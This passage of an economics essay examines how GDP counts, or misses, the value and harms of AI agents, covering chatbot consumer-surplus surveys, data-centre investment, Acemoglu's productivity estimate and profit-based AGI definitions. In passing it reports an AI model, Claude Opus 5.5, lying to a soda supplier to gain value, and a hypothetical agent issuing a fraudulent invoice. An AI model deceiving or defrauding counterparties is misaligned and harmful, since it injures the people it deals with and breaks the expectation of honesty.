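Agent D's $105 isn't production, because the victim never knowingly agreed to pay for nothing. But D's fraud can still raise GDP a little. If the victim is a household and pays a lawyer $12 of the $20 it spends on the dispute, that $12 counts in GDP as final spending. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* notes that accidents and pollution can also raise GDP, because people pay for repairs and cleanup.

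| Agent | Change in total surplus | What GDP records |
|---|---|---|
| A, for a household | +$250 | $150 |
| A, for a firm | +$250 | Only the firm's extra output |
| B | $0 | No change |
| C, for its owner | −$10 | $0 or $10 |
| C, in a fund that charges $20 | −$10 | $20 |
| D | −$25 | None of the $105, but possibly some of the $25 in costs |

Statisticians can apply these rules only to what they can see. If D's owner reported the $105 as income from software audits, they could mistakenly count it in GDP. But if the victim were a firm that had recorded the invoice as an ordinary purchase, the two errors would cancel.

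Many transfers between businesses also cancel out in GDP. When Claude Opus 5.5 lied to a soda supplier about its other offers, it moved up to $700 of value added from the supplier to its own shop, but GDP would have been the same without the lie.

Transfers from customers are harder to filter out. In an earlier example, a seller gained control of a market and raised the price from $100 to $120, and ten of its 100 customers left. Spending on the product rose from $10,000 to $10,800, so its contribution to GDP in current dollars went up. Real GDP, which removes price changes, falls by $1,000, the value of the ten lost sales at the old price. But if the workers and materials no longer needed for those sales make $1,000 worth of something else, real GDP is unchanged and doesn't show the $100 deadweight loss.

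### Computers for a contest

In another example, ten agents spent a total of $90,000 competing for a $100,000 licence. If they had spent it on buying computers, the purchases would count as $90,000 of investment, just as they would if the computers were meant for repairing software. Renting the computers would make no difference, because the company that owned them would have made the investment instead.

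The difference appears later, when the repair computers help produce something for sale and the contest computers don't. Net domestic product, which subtracts wear on equipment, would eventually deduct the whole $90,000, but far fewer people follow it than follow GDP.

BEA treats research spending similarly. Since 2013, it has counted this spending as investment, and it often values research that a firm does for itself at cost. If a company spends $1 million of its own computing on a mathematical proof and publishes the result for free, BEA would count roughly $1 million of investment, whether the proof opens up a new field or is useless.

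GDP therefore excludes some transfers, such as D's invoice and C's trading gain. It counts the cost of other transfers as output, including C's fund fee and the contest computers. It also omits any value users get beyond the price they pay. Economists have tried to estimate the size of the last two problems.

### Products that raise GDP and do harm

The economist Daron Acemoglu has estimated how much AI could add to productivity, and asked what happens if some of its new uses are harmful. Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, a paper that first circulated in 2024, starts from a short formula for AI's effect on existing work:

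rise in productivity = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu took an estimate that AI could help with about 20% of tasks and assumed that firms would find it worthwhile for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI cut labour costs by about 27%. Labour is a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the whole ten years. Acemoglu lowered this to 0.53% because the experiments had tested tasks that were unusually easy for AI.

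Those experiments used models released in 2022 or earlier, which could do far less than current ones, so the inputs are out of date even if the formula is sound. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects larger gains, with productivity and GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 and nearly 3% higher by 2055.

The formula covers only work that people already do, but AI will also create new tasks. Acemoglu's example of a new task with negative social value is designing algorithms for online manipulation. GDP excludes a fake invoice, but it includes the full value of a manipulative advertisement or app because people buy it willingly. In Acemoglu's illustration, harmful new tasks raise GDP by 2% and lower welfare by 0.72%, which is a welfare loss of 36 cents for each extra dollar of GDP.

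The 36 cents matches the result of a social media experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues. On average across TikTok and Instagram, students wanted about $53 to leave the app for a month while their friends stayed, but would have paid about $19, or 36% as much, for everyone to leave, including themselves. Each student used the app partly to avoid being the only one without it. The 36% is a rough guide to the harm per dollar of GDP, because the $53 is what the app was worth to a student, not what its owner earned.

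Critics accept that such products could exist but see no reason to expect so many. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post named after Acemoglu's paper, argues that he offers no empirical argument that most new AI products are bad. It also questions whether AI traps people as social media does, since someone who makes pictures with an image generator probably just enjoys it. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* adds that the paper estimates the harm from bad new tasks but ignores possible gains from good ones, though the paper's final productivity estimate leaves out both.

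These objections are fair when applied to the 2% figure, which is an illustration, not a forecast. But the trap is more plausible for some uses of AI than the critics allow. Tools for writing job proposals, lawsuits and grant applications could trap people, because anyone who stops using them falls behind rivals who keep using them. By contrast, using an assistant to understand a medical letter doesn't put anyone else at a disadvantage.

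### What users would want for giving AI up

The opposite error, missing the value of products that cost little or nothing, may be larger. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and other economists have proposed a supplement to GDP called GDP-B (the B stands for benefits). It estimates consumer surplus, which is the most people would pay for something minus its price, and adds the contribution of new and free goods to measured growth.

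Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied the method to chatbots. They surveyed about 1,500 American users in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. Each person saw one offer of $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500, and said whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return.

Fitting a curve to the answers shows what share of users would keep the tools at each price. The area under the curve, up to $500, is the average amount that users would want. It was $124.50 a month in 2026, up from $98 the year before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then calculated

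consumer surplus = $124.50 × 115 million users × 12 months = $172 billion a year

The 2025 figure was $116 billion. By one estimate, consumers worldwide spent about $14.2 billion on these tools that year. Even if all of that spending had come from Americans, sellers would have received only about 11% of the two figures combined, before subtracting the cost of running the tools. This fits Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only a small share of the value they create.

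The $172 billion is roughly 0.5% of US GDP, but it is a measure of consumer surplus, which GDP doesn't count. GDP also leaves out what people gain from bread and tap water beyond the price they pay, so chatbots' share of all consumer surplus must be smaller than 0.5%. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) made the same comparison for an earlier estimate of $97 billion and got 0.33% of GDP, less than its author had expected.

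The typical user wanted much less than the average to give up AI for a month. In 2026, half of users would have done so for about $11. The 2025 figure was $3.39, although the paper also gives it as $2.27. In 2024 data that Collis has presented, only 56% of users would have turned down $1.

The average is so much higher because 12% of users refused even $500. If each of them is counted at $500, they contribute $60 of the $124.50. Nearly half of the estimated surplus therefore comes from these users, and the survey didn't measure how much more than $500 they would have wanted. If they would have wanted $1,000 on average, the total would be about $255 billion. If some of them refused because they didn't take the question seriously, the total would be lower than estimated.

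Survey participants did not have to give anything up. In earlier work on Facebook, described in Brynjolfsson's (2025) slides on GDP-B, participants risked losing access, so they had a reason to answer carefully. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the survey but argue that it should affect both years about equally, which makes the growth in value more reliable than its level.

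Some of the surplus may already be in GDP. Nearly half of the users in the 2026 survey used AI for work. If a designer wants $200 to give up AI because it helps them take on more clients, GDP already includes the extra designs. Adding the $200 would count some of the gain twice.

The survey also asks each person about giving up AI alone. The students answered $53 to the same question about the app, even though it was making them worse off as a group by $19. A job applicant might want $100 to give up AI while rivals keep it, but nothing if everyone gave it up together. Asking both questions about AI would show how much of the $172 billion depends on keeping up with other people. The two answers would probably be close for looking things up, which 83% of users did, but they might differ for job applications.

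No one can divide the $172 billion among the companies that make the tools either, because respondents imagined losing all the tools at once. Someone who lost only ChatGPT could switch to Gemini the same day. The average user tried 2.6 products, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of different ones.

If an agent arranged a better tax preparer for a $3 fee and left the customer $37 better off, GDP would record the $3 but not the $37. If the agent's owner gained enough market power to charge $30, GDP in current dollars would record ten times as much for the same service.

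### Growth from building data centres

So far, AI has affected US GDP mainly by increasing spending on data centres and spending by people whose shares have gone up. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that, without investment in data centres and information technology, GDP would have grown at an annual rate of just 0.1% in the first half of 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*). That investment made up 4% of GDP but 92% of its growth, according to the same Fortune article.

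Such figures are easy to misread because they don't subtract imports. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a US data centre, including $75 million on chips from Taiwan. Investment rises by $100 million and imports rise by $75 million, so US GDP rises by only $25 million. The other $75 million counts as output in the countries that made the chips. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found that in the first three quarters of 2025, AI investment gave demand an outsized boost but added less to GDP growth.

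*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, November 2026) gives a fuller estimate. By the third quarter of 2026, investment in data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumed that 75% of this came from abroad, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP. He then ran the investment through the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy, in which extra demand raises interest rates and discourages other spending, such as housebuilding. In the model, GDP was about 0.3% higher than without the boom.

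Adding the rise in AI companies' share prices doubled the effect to 0.6%. The rise is a holding gain, so GDP doesn't count it as production. But shareholders who feel richer spend more, and GDP includes what they buy. A trader's profit can also raise GDP indirectly through spending, although whoever missed out on the gain may spend less.

Neither half of the 0.6% measures what AI does. A data centre under construction adds the same amount to GDP whether its chips are later used to design medicines, used to send spam or left idle. In Furman's simulation, if construction stopped and the share gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second.

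Furman left productivity out of the simulation and called the signs of a productivity gain "debatable and not large". A few months earlier, in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, he suggested that AI may have added a total of about 0.5 percentage points to US productivity since 2019. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD disagrees in the same report. He calculates that growth in output per worker in 2024 and 2025 didn't come from more efficient use of labour and equipment, and that this efficiency fell in 2026.

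Federal Reserve staff reached a conclusion between these two. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on productivity across the economy was still small, and that the recent improvement in productivity probably had causes that predate generative AI. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all.

A small effect on measured productivity is weak evidence that AI is creating little value. Furman describes three groups of firms: some have hired people to work out how to use AI but have seen no results yet, most haven't started using it seriously, and perhaps 10% have become much more productive. The last group's gains can disappear in a national average while the first group is still paying for work that hasn't produced results. The figures rule out a large increase in recorded output so far.

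### Changing the accounts

The United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025* keeps the basic framework of the previous edition, but it adds guidance on digitalisation and now treats data as an asset. According to Singh (2025), statisticians will value data by adding up the costs of collecting, organising and analysing it, including a return on the equipment used, and this may raise GDP significantly.

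Cost is often the only figure available for valuing data, but it doesn't depend on what the data is for. A company that spends $1 million on records of which customers fall for misleading offers counts as investing as much as one that spends $1 million on records of which treatments work. A new accounting rule can also raise measured output without anyone producing more, as with banks' interest margins.

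Real GDP could also understate the value of AI if statisticians mismeasure prices. National accountants are supposed to treat better quality as more output. Carollo and colleagues note that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because programs now include AI features. If the price of a program rises from $100 to $120 because of a new feature worth $20, real output has risen 20%. If statisticians miss the improvement, they will record 20% inflation and no growth.

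AI can even lower GDP by letting people do things for themselves. Suppose someone used to pay $200 for a tax return and now completes it with a free chatbot in the time it used to take to brief the preparer. They have the same return and $200 more to spend, but until they spend it, GDP is $200 lower. GDP doesn't count housework or do-it-yourself projects, so it no longer counts the tax return. The Cambridge economist Diane Coyle has argued for measuring how people use their time alongside what they buy, partly because digital tools keep moving work between firms and households. A time-use survey would show whether the chatbot saved its user time or took up more of it.

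Time surveys and GDP-B would both supplement GDP rather than replace it, which seems sensible. Governments need a measure of spending and income to set taxes and interest rates, and people can't pay taxes or wages with $172 billion of consumer surplus. But neither supplement would correct for the fund's fee or the contest computers, because both add benefits that GDP leaves out without subtracting output that helped nobody.

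### Profit and growth as tests of AI itself

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The definition mattered commercially because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, would have lost its rights to OpenAI's newest technology once OpenAI reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces what happened to the definition.

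The Information reported in December 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed in 2023 on a financial definition of AGI. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits that its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI. They dropped the clause on April 27, 2026. The Decoder reports that Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, regardless of what OpenAI's technology can do by then.

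The $100 billion made some sense as a contract term because it let the investors collect what OpenAI had promised them before they lost anything. But it is flawed as a measure of intelligence, just as an agent's bank balance is, because a lab could reach $100 billion by curing diseases, by taking customers from other software companies or by winning bets against amateurs.

Competition would distort the test further. Suppose one lab's models add $500 billion a year to total surplus. With no rivals, the lab might keep $100 billion of that. If five other labs sold equally good models, prices would fall, and it might keep only $5 billion. AGI would then appear further away by this test, even though more companies had achieved it.

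Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed companies' own announcements of AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2025, and said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10% a year. At that rate output doubles in a little over seven years, compared with about 35 years at 2%.

Growth is a better test than profit in one respect, because business stealing cancels out. If an AI company took its whole $100 billion from other software companies, GDP would be no higher. Construction alone would also be hard-pressed to produce 10% growth, since the largest building boom in decades has added 0.3% to US GDP. But the test would leave out value that people get for free and include harmful products that they pay for.

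The gain in GDP could also come very late. Carollo and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, as a sign that AI is speeding up research. Few people would call that work economically negligible in the long run, but it will add to GDP only if engineers find a use for it. Furman, who is optimistic about AI, expects it to raise annual productivity growth from about 1.5% to 2.5%, not to the 10% that some in Silicon Valley hope for.

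Forecasts of faster growth depend on AI doing research and copying itself. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND study, compares two simplified futures. In Tool World, AI only helps people work. In Agent World, agents do tasks at least as well as people and can copy themselves. Sytsma simulated both many times from 2025 to 2045. On average, GDP grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster in Agent World, which ended up about 3.6 times as large.

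A steady lead of 3.8 points a year would make an economy only about twice as large after 20 years. The average is 3.6 times as large because Agent World became several orders of magnitude larger in some simulations. For example, the average would also be 3.6 if nine simulations ended with an economy 1.7 times as large and the tenth ended with one 20.7 times as large. The median lead, which extreme cases affect less, was 2.6 points a year.

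The results depend most on how much computing power an agent needs and what share of the economy's income is invested in computing. The largest gains came when agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce. Sytsma estimates that restricting AI to use as a tool would be worthwhile only if the restriction brought benefits outside the model, such as safety or stability, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times annual GDP.

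Sytsma presents these futures as limits on what might happen, not predictions, and assumes that society solves AI safety and alignment and faces no major transition costs. The agents in this economy do research and other useful work. If a quarter of them instead competed for licences or traded ahead of the news, growth would be slower than in the model, but the computers they ran on would still count as investment.
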